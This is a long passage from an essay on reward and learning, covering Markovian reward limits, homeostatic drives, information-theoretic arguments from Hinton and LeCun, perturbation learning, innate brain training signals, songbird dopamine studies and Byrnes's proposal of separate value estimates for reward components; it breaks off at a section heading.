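Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter test, requiring a scalar Markov reward to rank all possible policies in the same order as the original goal with several objectives. They proved that this is possible only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of its objectives. Apart from trivial cases, no such reward exists for an agent that should do as well as possible on its worst objective, put safety first and use speed only to break ties, or maximise speed while keeping its safety score above a minimum.

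The result depends heavily on this test. Skalse and Abate point out that for any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy the best. They require a complete ranking because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. This is a good reason to consider more than the best policy, but misordering two bad policies does little harm if training soon moves past both. Their proof also keeps the agent's states fixed, so running totals cannot be added to them, and defines goals in terms of average returns, as in the last column of the table.

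They reach a similar conclusion about risk. Consider an agent that values its coins at the square root of their number. If it has none, it prefers 4 coins for certain (a value of 2) to an even chance of 10 or nothing (an average value of about 1.6). If it already has 100 coins, it prefers the gamble (an average value of about 10.24, compared with 10.20 for the certain coins). A reward that ignores how many coins the agent has cannot produce both choices. Lowering the reward for ten coins can make an agent cautious about one gamble, but it does not give the agent a consistent attitude to its total wealth.

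Skalse and Abate proved that for discount rates of 0.5 or more, no Markov reward can reproduce the standard formulas for risk aversion across every possible course of events. But the designer could add information to the state. For example, if the value of a collection of coins is the square root of their number, the state could include the number collected so far. The designer could then reward each new coin by the increase in the square root, which is 1 for the first coin and about 0.05 for the hundredth.

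Some goals concern what an agent could do, such as "always be able to get back to the start". If the designer knows the building, a reward can penalise the agent for going through any door that locks behind it. But no single ordinary reward function works in every building, because the same door may lock in one and not in another. The designer needs a more elaborate rule that takes account of how the building works. This rule could still produce a single number, and adding more numbers to an ordinary reward would not solve the problem.

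### Many needs in one reward

In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a homeostatic model of how an animal with many needs could have a scalar reward. In this model, the animal tries to keep its body in a certain state. A drive measures how far the body is from that state, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls.

Suppose the drive is the square of the animal's water deficit. A sip that reduces the deficit from 5 to 4 gives a reward of 25 − 16 = 9, while a sip that reduces it from 1 to 0 gives a reward of only 1. Another sip would take the animal past its target and give a reward of −1.

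With several needs, drive can be the sum of the squared deficits. An animal with a water deficit of 5 and a food deficit of 2 has a drive of 25 + 4 = 29. If a sip or a bite lowers its deficit by 1, a sip gives a reward of 25 − 16 = 9 and a bite gives 4 − 1 = 3, so the animal should drink. Once its water deficit has fallen to 1, a sip gives 1 and a bite still gives 3, so it should eat. The relative value of food and water changes with the state of the body, even though the reward function stays the same.

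The balanced policy from the earlier example also earns the most under this reward. If the agent starts the day with a deficit of 10 in both food and water, its drive is 200. Either extreme policy removes one deficit and leaves the other at 10, so the drive falls to 100 and the agent earns 100. The balanced policy leaves two deficits of 6, so the drive falls to 72 and the agent earns 128. The agent gets its reward at every bite and sip, and the deficits in its body track the running totals.

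A scalar reward loses some information. A reward of 9 can come from water or from food, and the animal has to use its senses to tell which. Simulated agents that keep their needs separate might therefore learn better, but that would not show that a scalar reward cannot specify the goal.

### Survival limits

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) accept that a fixed drive function can turn many needs into one number, but argue that the difficulty comes from the form of the needs. An animal dies if its temperature or water content goes beyond certain limits, so they see a drive as a minimum requirement to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget.

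Suppose the animal can spend the day in one of three places, and its average risk of death must not exceed 2 per cent a day:

| Place | Food | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 4% |
| Woods | 5 | 1% |
| Burrow | 0 | 0% |

The animal prefers the woods to the field because the field is too dangerous. Now suppose it spends a random half of its days in the burrow. If it spends the other half in the field, it averages 5 units of food at a risk of 2 per cent, which is within the limit. If it spends that half in the woods, it averages only 2.5 units. It now prefers the field to the woods, and this reversal violates independence. Hamidi and Deacon correctly conclude that no scalar reward can express such a goal.

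It is much less clear that lethal limits give animals goals of this kind. The preference reversed because the limit applied to the average risk, but a lethal limit applies to the animal's actual body. An animal that is equally likely to have a temperature of 20 or 54 degrees has an average of 37, but it dies either way. A scalar reward can reflect this because a dead animal receives no more reward. The value of each option is then its immediate reward minus the future reward the animal can expect to lose. If the animal's future is worth 100 points, a day in the field is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and a day in the woods 5 − 1 = 4, so it should choose the field. If its future is worth 200 points, the field is worth 2 and the woods 3, so it should choose the woods. Mixing in days in the burrow does not reverse either preference.

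Continuity would also fail if death were so bad that no amount of food could justify any risk of it, but animals risk death when they cross open ground to eat. To make their case, Hamidi and Deacon would need evidence that animals keep their average risk below a fixed limit, and they offer none. The argument applies better to machines, because a regulator may well set a maximum accident rate for a fleet of cars.

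They also argue that evolution violates completeness, because grass and grasshoppers survive in different ways and there is no fact about which way is better. But completeness concerns the preferences of one agent or its designer, and neither grass nor grasshoppers choose between these ways of surviving. If only survival counts, everything that survives ranks equally, and completeness allows ties.

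### Does the learner's capacity matter?

The proofs about Markov rewards do not depend on the size of the learner. In the two-room task, the acceptable policies together have the same total reward as the unacceptable ones, whether the agent uses a table with four entries or a network with a billion weights. A larger network may find the policy with the highest reward more reliably, but its size doesn't change which policy that is.

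Capability can affect how much a limit matters in practice. A poor learner rewarded with a weighted sum of food and water might settle on the balanced policy because it never discovered the extremes, while a better learner would find them and go without one or the other. But Skalse and Abate ask for a complete ranking of policies because learners get stuck with imperfect ones, and this reason applies less to learners that are better at finding the best policy.

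Capacity matters most when the reward depends on the past. A running total takes little memory, but Bowling and colleagues note that some goals require a complete record of what has happened, and an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute the reward. Abel and colleagues point out that learning also becomes harder, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. With four possibilities at each step, there are about a million histories of ten steps and a trillion of twenty. A learner with more capacity can remember and distinguish more of these histories, so it can pursue some goals with a scalar reward that a smaller learner cannot.

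## The view that a large learner needs more information than reward carries

A reward can specify a goal perfectly and still give the learner very little information each time it is received. A larger learner has more connections to adjust, so some researchers conclude that it needs more informative training signals. Unlike the proofs about Markov rewards, this argument depends on the learner's capacity.

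### Hinton's count of synapses and seconds

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who introduced backpropagation, made this argument with a simple count while answering questions on Reddit in 2014, in a session that a blog later reposted as *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016). The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its neurons, but a person lives for only about 10⁹ seconds (32 years). The brain therefore has to set about 10⁵ synapses for every second of life. Hinton concluded that it must do a lot of unsupervised learning, meaning learning without labels or rewards, because only the senses can supply 10⁵ constraints per second.

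Constraints work like equations, in that fixing a set of unknowns takes as many of them as there are unknowns. A learner that tried to predict a picture of 320 by 320 pixels every second would get about 100,000 errors to learn from each time, whereas a reward every second would give it one. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so there are fewer independent constraints than pixels, but even after a large correction for this, prediction would provide far more constraints than reward.

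Hinton had made a similar argument about evolution nine years earlier. In *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* (Hinton, 2005), he estimated that our perceptual systems have about 10¹³ synapses and a few hundred million seconds of visual experience, which again leaves tens of thousands of synapses to set per second. He doubted that a few million generations of evolution could have set them, "because fitness is a scalar". He bet that evolution had instead produced a learning algorithm that uses gradients. A gradient contains a separate rate of change for every connection, and Hinton claimed that such gradients provide millions of bits of information per second. Backpropagation adds no information of its own, though, so those bits must come from what the learner observes or from the right answers it receives.

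Hinton's 2014 slides, *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, use the same two numbers to make a different point, that a brain can get synapses much more easily than training examples. It can therefore learn with a huge network and little data, as long as it adds strong random noise to the activity of its neurons. The noise has a similar effect to averaging the answers of many different networks, which makes the brain less likely to mistake coincidences in its data for real patterns.

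The two conclusions are hard to combine. If noise lets a network learn well from far fewer examples than it has connections, it does not need a constraint for each connection. Perhaps the senses supply most of the constraints and noise makes up for the shortfall, but then the number of connections no longer shows how many constraints are enough.

### LeCun's ranking

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, compares kinds of learning by how much each asks the learner to predict. At a conference in 2016, as Analytics India Magazine reports, he described intelligence as a cake that consists mostly of unsupervised learning, with supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Slides by LeCun (2022) attach numbers to the three parts:

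| Kind of learning | What the learner predicts | Information per example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A scalar reward that arrives once in a while | A few bits, for some examples |
| Supervised learning | A category or a few numbers that people supply | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Self-supervised learning | Any part of its input from the rest, such as the next frames of a video | Millions of bits |

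LeCun also links these numbers to capacity. Synced (2019) quotes him as saying that the number of examples a large learner needs depends on how much information it has to predict: "The more you ask of the machine, the larger it can be." This is weaker than the claim that a large machine needs a rich signal, because a learner that gets little information from each example could make up for it with more examples. This requires access to more examples, which a program that plays chess against itself has but an animal often lacks.

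The ranking measures the size of what the learner predicts, which is a poor guide to how much there is to learn. A frame of television static contains millions of bits, but nobody could predict them from the previous frame, and a learner would gain nothing useful from studying them. In a video of a street, the movement of the cars is worth learning, but the exact flicker of the leaves is mostly noise. However, even if only one bit in a thousand were useful, an example containing millions of bits would still provide thousands of useful ones, compared with a few from a reward.

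### The information in a pass or a fail

For the simplest reward, which only indicates whether an attempt succeeded, one can calculate the limit exactly. If a learner succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward carries the most information, an average of 1 bit per attempt, when the learner succeeds 50 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the average falls to about 0.08 bits. Each success then carries about 6.6 bits, but the other 99 per cent of attempts are expected failures, which carry only about 0.014 bits each. The average is also about 0.08 bits at a success rate of 99 per cent, so a designer who wants to keep the reward informative has to make the tasks harder as the learner improves.

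Word-by-word correction carries much more. Suppose that the learner writes an answer of 1,000 words. The information it gets back depends on the kind of feedback and on how well it can already predict that feedback:

| Feedback on the answer | Assumption | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The learner passes 50 per cent of the time | 1 bit |
| Pass or fail | The learner passes 1 per cent of the time | 0.08 bits |
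| A right-or-wrong mark on every word | Each word has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others | 81 bits |
| The right word at every position | The learner gave each right word a probability of 1 in 8 | 3,000 bits |

A probability of 1 in 8 corresponds to 3 bits per word, because 8 is 2³. On these assumptions, one corrected answer contains as much information as 3,000 pass-or-fail results at a success rate of 50 per cent, or about 37,000 at 1 per cent.

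But the calculation in the last row treats the teacher's text as the only right answer, when there are usually many. Much of the 3,000 bits therefore describes the teacher's preferences in wording, such as "large" over "big", and a learner can absorb all of these preferences without getting better at the task. The single bit in the first row is entirely about whether the learner's own answer succeeded, and that answer may be better than the teacher's.

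The calculation confirms that, for Hinton's count, reward alone could not determine the strength of every synapse. A person who received a pass or a fail every second for 10⁹ seconds, and passed half the time, would collect 10⁹ bits, or one for every 100,000 synapses.

### Learning from random changes

Besides having enough information, a learner needs a way to use it to adjust its weights. Suppose a network cannot compute gradients and its only feedback is one number that reaches every connection. The simplest method is to change one weight slightly, keep the change if the loss falls, reverse it otherwise, and go on to the next weight (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016, *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*). With 10¹⁴ synapses and one trial per second, trying each one once would take about three million years.

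The network could also change all its weights at once. The four-weight network from the explanation of backpropagation has weights of 5, 2, 1 and −2 and a loss of 0.5. Adding 0.01 to the first, second and fourth weights and subtracting 0.01 from the third lowers the loss by about 0.04, so the network keeps all four changes. But backpropagation would have lowered the first and fourth weights, so those two moved the wrong way. The change in loss can't show this because it combines the effects of all four changes.

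Over many trials, these mistakes cancel out. For small changes,

change in loss ≈ g₁n₁ + g₂n₂ + g₃n₃ + …

where n₁ is the random change to the first weight and g₁ is its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. To adjust the first weight, the network multiplies the change in loss by n₁. The first term becomes g₁n₁², which always has the same sign as g₁. The other terms are positive as often as negative, so they average out to zero. On average, the weight gets the adjustment that backpropagation would have given it. But every extra weight adds another irrelevant term, and the network needs more trials to average these terms out.

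Raman and O'Leary (2021), in *Frozen algorithms*, calculate how closely the change made in a single trial aligns with the best direction. A score of 1 means exact alignment and 0 means a right angle. The average for a network with N synapses is about √(2/(πN)), which is 0.08 for a hundred synapses and 0.0008 for a million.

In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung (2005) calculated how much this slows learning. They analysed a network with a single layer of weights between N inputs and M outputs, trained to copy another network's responses to random inputs. They compared three methods. Gradient descent uses the exact gradient. Weight perturbation changes every weight at random, as in the example above. Node perturbation adds noise to the outputs and adjusts each weight in proportion to the noise at its output, the input it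 carried and the resulting change in the loss.

The conference version by Werfel and colleagues gives the full derivation. If each method uses the step size that suits it best, learning time grows in proportion to N for gradient descent, MN for node perturbation and MN² for weight perturbation. Their formulas imply roughly the following numbers of examples to bring the error down to 37 per cent of its starting value, leaving aside a small error that the noise itself causes:

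| Network | Weights | Gradient descent | Node perturbation | Weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 inputs, 25 outputs | 500 | 20 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 inputs, 1 output | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |

Simulations of the 500-weight network agreed with the theory. These figures are close to a worst case, because the random inputs varied equally in all directions. When a problem effectively has fewer dimensions, perturbation does better. All three methods learn at the same rate if they take equally tiny steps, so the exact gradient learns faster only because it allows much larger steps.

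Both perturbation methods receive the same single number from outside the network. Node perturbation is N times faster than weight perturbation because it also uses the input to each weight, which the network already has. Gradient descent is M times faster again because it uses a separate error for each output, which requires someone to supply the correct outputs. A network with one output has only one error, so node perturbation is as fast as gradient descent in that case, however many inputs there are.

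A reinforcement learning agent can try out random actions instead of random weights. If it uses backpropagation to calculate how each weight affected those actions, the amount of irrelevant variation it has to average out depends mainly on how many choices it makes between rewards. An agent that makes a thousand choices before each reward has a hard credit assignment problem whether it has a million weights or a trillion.

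*Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation* (Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer, 2022) later complicated the ranking of the two perturbation methods by examining tasks that extend over time. Suppose a network has 100 neurons and 10,000 weights, and an attempt lasts 1,000 time steps. If node perturbation adds fresh noise to every neuron at every step, it uses 100,000 random numbers per attempt, while weight perturbation needs only 10,000, one for each weight.

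Correlated inputs, such as neighbouring pixels that are usually alike, are a further difficulty because they make node perturbation's adjustments more biased. Hiratani and colleagues showed this in *On the Stability and Scalability of Node Perturbation Learning*, according to *Effective Learning with Node Perturbation in Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023). The 2023 paper proposes speeding up learning by removing correlations between neurons' activities, which makes it easier to identify the neuron whose noise changed the result. This improves credit assignment without adding anything to the reward.

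### Between one number and a separate error for every neuron

*Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020), a review by Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others, orders learning methods by how precise each neuron's feedback is. The scale runs from methods like perturbation, near the low end, which sends every neuron the same number, to backpropagation at the high end, which computes an exact and separate error for every neuron. Other methods fall in between because they give each neuron its own error but compute it imprecisely.

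For the four-weight network, backpropagation sends the output error of 1 back through the output weights of 1 and −2, so the two middle units get errors of 1 and −2. A brain would have trouble doing this, because the connections carrying errors backwards would need the same strengths as those carrying signals forwards. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, tried sending the errors back through random weights. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the middle units would get errors of 0.5 and 0.3, and the second would have the wrong sign. The method still trained networks with several layers, because the forward weights gradually adapted to the random ones until the errors became useful.

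Another intermediate method, from *Learning to solve the credit assignment problem* (2020), uses perturbation to improve the backward connections. The network adds noise to its neurons and measures how the loss, a single broadcast number, changes. It uses these measurements to learn how to send a detailed error signal backwards, rather than relying on them for every adjustment.

Raman and O'Leary give an everyday example of the same process. A tennis coach gives every serve a mark out of ten. At first the player has no idea what to change, but after many serves she notices that the mark is higher when she hits the ball harder or keeps her head up. She now has separate feedback on her arm and her head, although the coach still provides only one number. (A coach who commented on each of them would have saved her a lot of serves.)

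Hinton's slides suggest that each neuron might represent its own error by the rate at which its activity changes as information about the right answer travels back from the top of the network. If a neuron's activity rises, the synapses that were driving it become stronger. *Backpropagation and the Brain* develops this idea and concludes that evolution would probably favour getting as close as possible to the gradient (quoted in Yuan, *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*, 2020). But arguments about what evolution should have favoured are weak evidence, and neuroscientists can look directly for separate teaching signals in the cortex. Hinton himself became less confident, saying in a 2022 interview (AIhub, *What is AI?*) that he was beginning to think the brain probably does not use backpropagation.

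The learning method also determines whether size helps or hurts. Raman and O'Leary report that extra neurons can make learning faster and better, even when a smaller network could in theory do the task perfectly, as long as the accuracy of the adjustments does not fall too quickly as the network grows. With perturbation it does fall quickly, which counteracts the benefit of the extra neurons. A larger network therefore needs a learning algorithm that assigns credit well, rather than a richer reward.

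### More connections than data

A learner does not necessarily need as much information as it has room to store. Hinton's count would therefore prove much more if a learner had to set every connection separately. Rocki (2015), in *Thinking Required*, uses the count as if this were the case, arguing that labels alone could not provide the 10⁵ or so bits that the brain has room to store for every second of life.

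Hinton described a test of this in the AIhub interview. He counted each shift of gaze as one training example. People make perhaps ten billion in a lifetime, so they have at least 10,000 synapses per example. He then trained a network with about the same ratio, using roughly half a billion weights for 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and it worked. A label that picks one digit out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits, so the labels together contained about 200,000 bits, or one bit for every 2,500 weights.

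A network of this kind has enough weights to memorise random labels. When the labels are correct, it still finds the real patterns in the images and does well on new ones. Hinton's explanation is that the network soon makes no errors on its training examples and then stops changing, though he added that it would be nice to understand properly why large networks find the real patterns. The result shows that one cannot calculate how much information a learner needs by counting its connections. It comes from an easy task, though, and does not mean that any amount of data is enough for any network.

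The network also got information from the images, because every correction depended on the image as well as the label. For example, a learner might have one weight for each pixel of a 100,000-pixel picture and get an unexpected reward while looking at an acorn. In the simplest learning rule, each weight changes by the reward prediction error multiplied by the brightness of its pixel, so this one reward adds a faint copy of the whole picture to the weights. The information in a reward therefore limits how much the learner can find out about which things are worth having, but not how much it can store about the world.

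Most weights can develop without labels or rewards. Hinton's slides describe networks that learn first to reconstruct images and then to classify them. Most of the information in the final weights comes from the images, and the labels slightly modify the features rather than create them. In 2005, Hinton reported an early success in learning from the images themselves. A network with 1.7 million connections learned to generate images of digits together with their labels, and it misread 1.25 per cent of new digits. The best networks trained by ordinary backpropagation, without being tailored to the task, misread 1.5 per cent.

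Reward can replace labels in these networks. An agent that has already learned to tell acorns from stones by watching the world may need only a few rewards to learn that acorns are good to eat. Similarly, engineers first train language models to predict text, and can then train them with reward while adjusting only a small share of the weights.

### What the reward still has to supply

An agent cannot learn what to do from prediction alone, as Silver, Singh and colleagues also argue. A perfect model of a forest would be as useful to an agent that collected stones as to one that collected acorns. The agent has to learn its goal from the reward or from somebody who tells it.

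The amount of reward information needed to identify a goal can be small. Suppose an agent knows that its reward follows one of a million possible rules. If it could choose tests that each ruled out half of the remaining rules, twenty yes-or-no rewards would be enough to find the right one, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A more complicated goal would take more rewards. The number depends on how many goals are possible and how well the agent can choose its tests, and it is the same for a small network as for a large one.

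Hinton's count and LeCun's ranking are therefore good arguments for richer training signals, such as errors in predicting sensory input and separate corrections inside the network, but much weaker arguments for a richer reward. Sutton also wants agents to learn from everything they observe, so on this point he is closer to Hinton and LeCun than the cherry image suggests.

A learner that rarely succeeds still poses a practical problem. Predicting its observations may teach it a great deal about its surroundings without leading it to a first success, and until it succeeds, its failures all receive much the same reward. The video model had this problem on FlowFree until it received partial credit, which was still a single number but distinguished a bad attempt from a nearly correct one.

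## The view that the brain learns from many innate signals

An animal that learned only from survival and reproduction would have the same problem as the video model on FlowFree. Nearly all its attempts would bring no reward, and its first clear failure would kill it. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist formerly at DeepMind, argues that evolution solved this problem with intermediate rewards. Food and warmth feel good right away, and so do play and exploration, which have no immediate use but teach skills the animal will need later.

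### Different signals for different parts of the brain

In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain has many loss functions, which they call cost functions. One area might reduce movement errors while another reduces surprise at what the eyes see. An area might compute its own cost function or receive it from another area, and the cost functions might change as the animal grows. For example, a baby's visual system could learn simple contrasts first and faces later.

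The three researchers agree with Hinton that the senses supply a huge amount of data. Their worry is that a learner that simply predicts this data has no reason to learn what a human needs, in the order in which a human needs it. Hands, for example, take up little of what a baby sees, but they show what people are doing. As an example of how innate rules could help, they describe a computer model that Shimon Ullman and colleagues published in 2012. It learns to find hands without any labelled pictures:

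1. A simple built-in rule looks for things that set other things in motion, and labels them as probable hands.
2. A second detector uses these labels to learn what hands look like, so it can also find hands that are still.
3. Another learns where hands usually are in relation to the rest of the body. The detectors then supply labels for one another.
4. People tend to look at their hands, so the model can use the position of the hands to learn which way a face is looking.

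The finished detector is better than the rule it started from. Suppose a hand appears in 2% of the patches of a scene but in 60% of the patches the rule selects. Hands are then thirty times as common in the detector's examples as in the scene. The other 40% of the examples are mistakes, such as a swinging door or a passing cat, that have little in common with each other. Because hands look alike, the detector can learn their common pattern and ignore most of the mistakes.

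Some animals clearly have innate rules about what to learn. Ducklings memorise their parent's appearance and use the memory to guide later learning, such as how to forage. Indigo buntings, which migrate at night, learn the pattern of the stars before they leave the nest. Human babies are drawn from birth to anything with two dark dots above a line, which roughly resembles a face. These cases show that evolution can direct learning, but they don't show that babies learn about hands as Ullman's model does, which psychologists were still investigating in 2016.

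Most of these signals are not rewards. For example, the rule that finds hands supplies a label, and the detector learns from its errors in predicting that label. The proposal is therefore consistent with the claim in "Reward is enough" that a scalar reward can specify an animal's goal, but it conflicts with the paper's argument against giving each ability its own training signal.

Marblestone still holds this view. In December 2025, he told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that his "personal hunch" was that AI researchers had neglected very specific loss functions. Researchers like mathematically simple ones, such as the error in predicting the next word. He thinks evolution may have produced the equivalent of a lot of computer code, with loss functions that vary by brain area and switch on at different ages. In his essay, he writes that AI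 researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules, but that training signals remain "deeply underexplored".

Patel suggested that this would also explain how such a small genome can build an intelligent brain. He put the human genome at 3 gigabytes, but it has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it holds at most 0.75 gigabytes, or 6 billion bits. With Hinton's figure of 10¹⁴ synapses, that is about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. The genome therefore cannot store the strengths of the synapses, but a thousand short rules for computing rewards would fit easily. This makes it plausible that evolution stored many such rules, but it is not evidence that they are the reason humans learn quickly.

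### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed the idea into a model of the whole brain. In his model, the learning subsystem includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the striatum and the cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. Its outputs are useless at first and improve over a lifetime. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and genes determine most of how it works. It runs reflexes, releases hormones, and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. According to the model, the cortices of squirrels and humans learn in much the same way, and squirrels learn to bury nuts while humans learn to impress each other mainly because their steering subsystems reward different things.

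The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. For example, mice run away from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is often a bird of prey. The visual cortex could learn to detect such shapes, but the neurons that did so would differ between mice, so genes could not connect the right ones to the escape circuit in advance. A separate visual area in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, detects some shapes and movements without learning them.

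Byrnes also argues that reward should not train every part of the brain. He imagines a camper who wakes up to find a huge spider running towards him. If this bad experience trained the camper's whole brain to make a repeat less likely, he might learn to close his tent, but his visual system might also learn not to see spiders. Perception therefore has to learn from a signal that favors accuracy, whether what is perceived is good or bad. This is a strong argument for more than one training signal, but only one of them needs to be a reward. AlphaZero already has this separation, because its value estimate is trained to match the result of the game, with no bonus for predicting a win.

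### How a fear of spiders reaches the word "spider"

A steering subsystem might have an innate rule for small dark things that scuttle towards the body. It cannot have one for the English word "spider", yet most people would jump if someone told them that there was a spider on their back. Byrnes explains this with learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors:

1. Something small and dark runs towards a child. The steering subsystem makes her flinch and sends a negative reward.
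2. A predictor in the learning subsystem receives signals from much of the cortex. It learns to predict the flinch from what was active just before.
3. Inputs that help to predict the flinch gain influence, and the others lose it.
4. The prediction goes back to the steering subsystem, which can react to it with goosebumps or a negative reward even if there is no spider in sight.

A simplified example shows how the predictor picks out the right input. Suppose all weights start at zero, and the predictor adds up the weights of the active inputs, then changes each of those weights by half of the prediction error.

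| Event | Prediction | Flinch | Weights afterwards (word, kitchen, garden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hears "spider" in the kitchen and one runs at her | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| She is in the kitchen and nothing happens | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0 |
| The same again | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5, 0.125, 0 |
| She hears "spider" in the garden and one runs at her | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75, 0.125, 0.25 |

If somebody now says "spider" in the bathroom, the predictor outputs 0.75, although the child has never encountered a spider there. Marblestone told Patel that the predictor can generalise this way because its inputs include abstract concepts. A book about spiders, or a room known for them, can activate the same concept as the word.

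In Byrnes's model, the fear does not necessarily fade when someone says the word and no spider appears. The steering subsystem can either correct a predictor with information from its own senses or accept the prediction as it stands. If it accepts the prediction, there is no error to learn from, and the fear persists.

Byrnes thinks that the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors. One estimates how good or bad a thought is overall, like a value function, and others predict particular reactions, such as crying, laughing or tasting salt. He argues that one overall estimate would not be enough, citing an experiment on rats that had learned to dislike a lever that came with a squirt of extremely salty water. When the experimenters made the rats short of salt, the rats went to the lever at once, before they had tasted the salt in their new condition. Their old estimate for the lever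 was bad, so this is good evidence that they had also stored the fact that it meant salt. But a rat with a scalar reward could do the same if it remembered that the lever led to salt and its reward depended on how much salt its body needed.

Marblestone writes in Asterisk that the details of the theory are far from validated. The innate part has the best support. Researchers have found circuits in the hypothalamus of mice that make isolated animals seek company, and others that control mating. They have also found circuits involved in the laughter of tickled rats. It is much less certain that learned predictors connect such circuits to concepts as Byrnes describes.

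### Two signals for one songbird

A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor and then practises until his own song resembles it, though nobody rewards him for singing well. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) infers that such a learner must construct its own reward function, presumably by comparing what it hears with what it wants to achieve.

Byrnes uses songbirds to argue that two parts of one brain can need different rewards. One part controls the notes, and it should get a higher reward for a better song. Another part decides whether to practise or look for food, and it should get a higher reward for practising when the song is worse, because a poor singer needs the practice more.

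Suppose song quality runs from 0 to 10 and an hour of foraging gives a reward of 2. If both parts of the brain receive the quality as their reward, a beginner who sings at quality 1 will go foraging and never improve, while an expert at quality 9 will practise all day. If both receive 10 minus the quality, the beginner will practise but learn to sing badly. Giving the quality to the part that controls the notes, and 10 minus the quality to the part that chooses between practising and foraging, solves both problems. The beginner then gets a reward of 9 for practising, improves, and switches to foraging once the quality passes 8. Byrnes thinks evolution found this solution, and cites a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg.

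Unlike those two rewards, a reward for improvement works for the whole bird. He would receive it only when he beat his own best song, and it would equal the size of the improvement. An hour of practice might raise a beginner's best by 0.5 and an expert's by 0.01. If an hour of foraging is worth 0.1 on this scale, the beginner practises and the expert forages, and neither gains anything by singing badly. But most songs fall short of the record and earn nothing, so the bird can't tell from the reward which of them came close. Separate signals would therefore help him learn faster, though a single number could still represent his goal.

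There is good evidence that the finch's brain has a signal for the quality of his song. *Integrative neural mechanisms for social communication of learned vocal behavior* (2025) reports that activity in the ventral tegmental area, a major source of dopamine, reflects the errors a finch hears in his own singing. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (2026) reports that dopamine in the part of the brain that learns the song also tracks the quality of single syllables. The same paper found a dopamine signal at the start of the song in birds about 89 days old, but not in birds about 70 days old. This resembles the way dopamine bursts move to earlier cues as an animal learns to expect a reward. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the dopamine pathway into the song circuit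 is critical for changing the song.

The evidence for a separate signal about whether to sing is weaker. In canaries, damage to another region that contains dopamine neurons stops males from singing to females but does not affect their other singing. Marblestone notes that the error signals weaken when a bird sings to a potential mate, which would stop him from revising his song during the performance. These findings show that the presence of a potential mate affects both whether a bird sings and whether he learns from his mistakes, but they don't show that practice feels more rewarding to a bad singer.

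Company can also help a bird learn its song in the first place. In *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches* (2024), young males heard the same recorded song 40 times a day. Eighteen lived with an adult female and fifteen lived alone. As adults, the males raised with a female matched the recording better, with a median similarity of 46 per cent compared with 28 per cent. Female zebra finches do not sing, so they could not have demonstrated the song. Their calls may have given the males feedback on their singing, or the males with company may have been healthier or keener to practise.

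### A separate value for each reward

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), Byrnes assumes that an AI agent's total reward is the sum of several components, such as one for obeying instructions and one for learning. He proposes giving the agent each component separately and having it learn a value for each one by temporal-difference learning. The agent would then add up these values whenever it had to choose.

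Suppose that an agent can tell a joke or read a book, and has learned these values:

| Plan | Approval | Curiosity | Rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a joke | 6 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| Read a book | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The agent tells the joke, as it would have with only the totals, but its designers can now see that it does so for approval. If they decide that they shouldn't have rewarded approval, they can leave out that column. The totals become −1 and 4, and the agent immediately prefers the book. An agent that had learned only the totals would have to tell jokes without reward until its estimate fell. Less direct effects of rewarding approval would take longer to disappear. Byrnes gives the example of a person who watches football only because it once helped him fit in. He would keep watching for some time after he stopped caring what his friends thought.

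This is the problem of the kitchen robot whose owner has a baby. Vamplew and colleagues would have the robot learn several policies in advance, whereas Byrnes would have it learn one policy and several values. He estimates that the extra values would need only a few per cent more computation, because the network needs a few more outputs, while separate policies would multiply the computation several times. Byrnes's agent would still consider its old habits after the reward changed, but it would reject them when it evaluated them.

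Leaving out a column gives only approximate values, because the 3 points for curiosity depend on what the agent expected to do after opening the book, and it formed that expectation when it still wanted approval. If it would have put the book down to join some friends, it may now read for longer and learn more. The agent's behaviour changes at once, but it still has to relearn some values. A reader of the proposal also pointed out that an agent with a good model of the world can work out the effects of a new reward before it acts, without keeping separate values.

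### Less data or better motives

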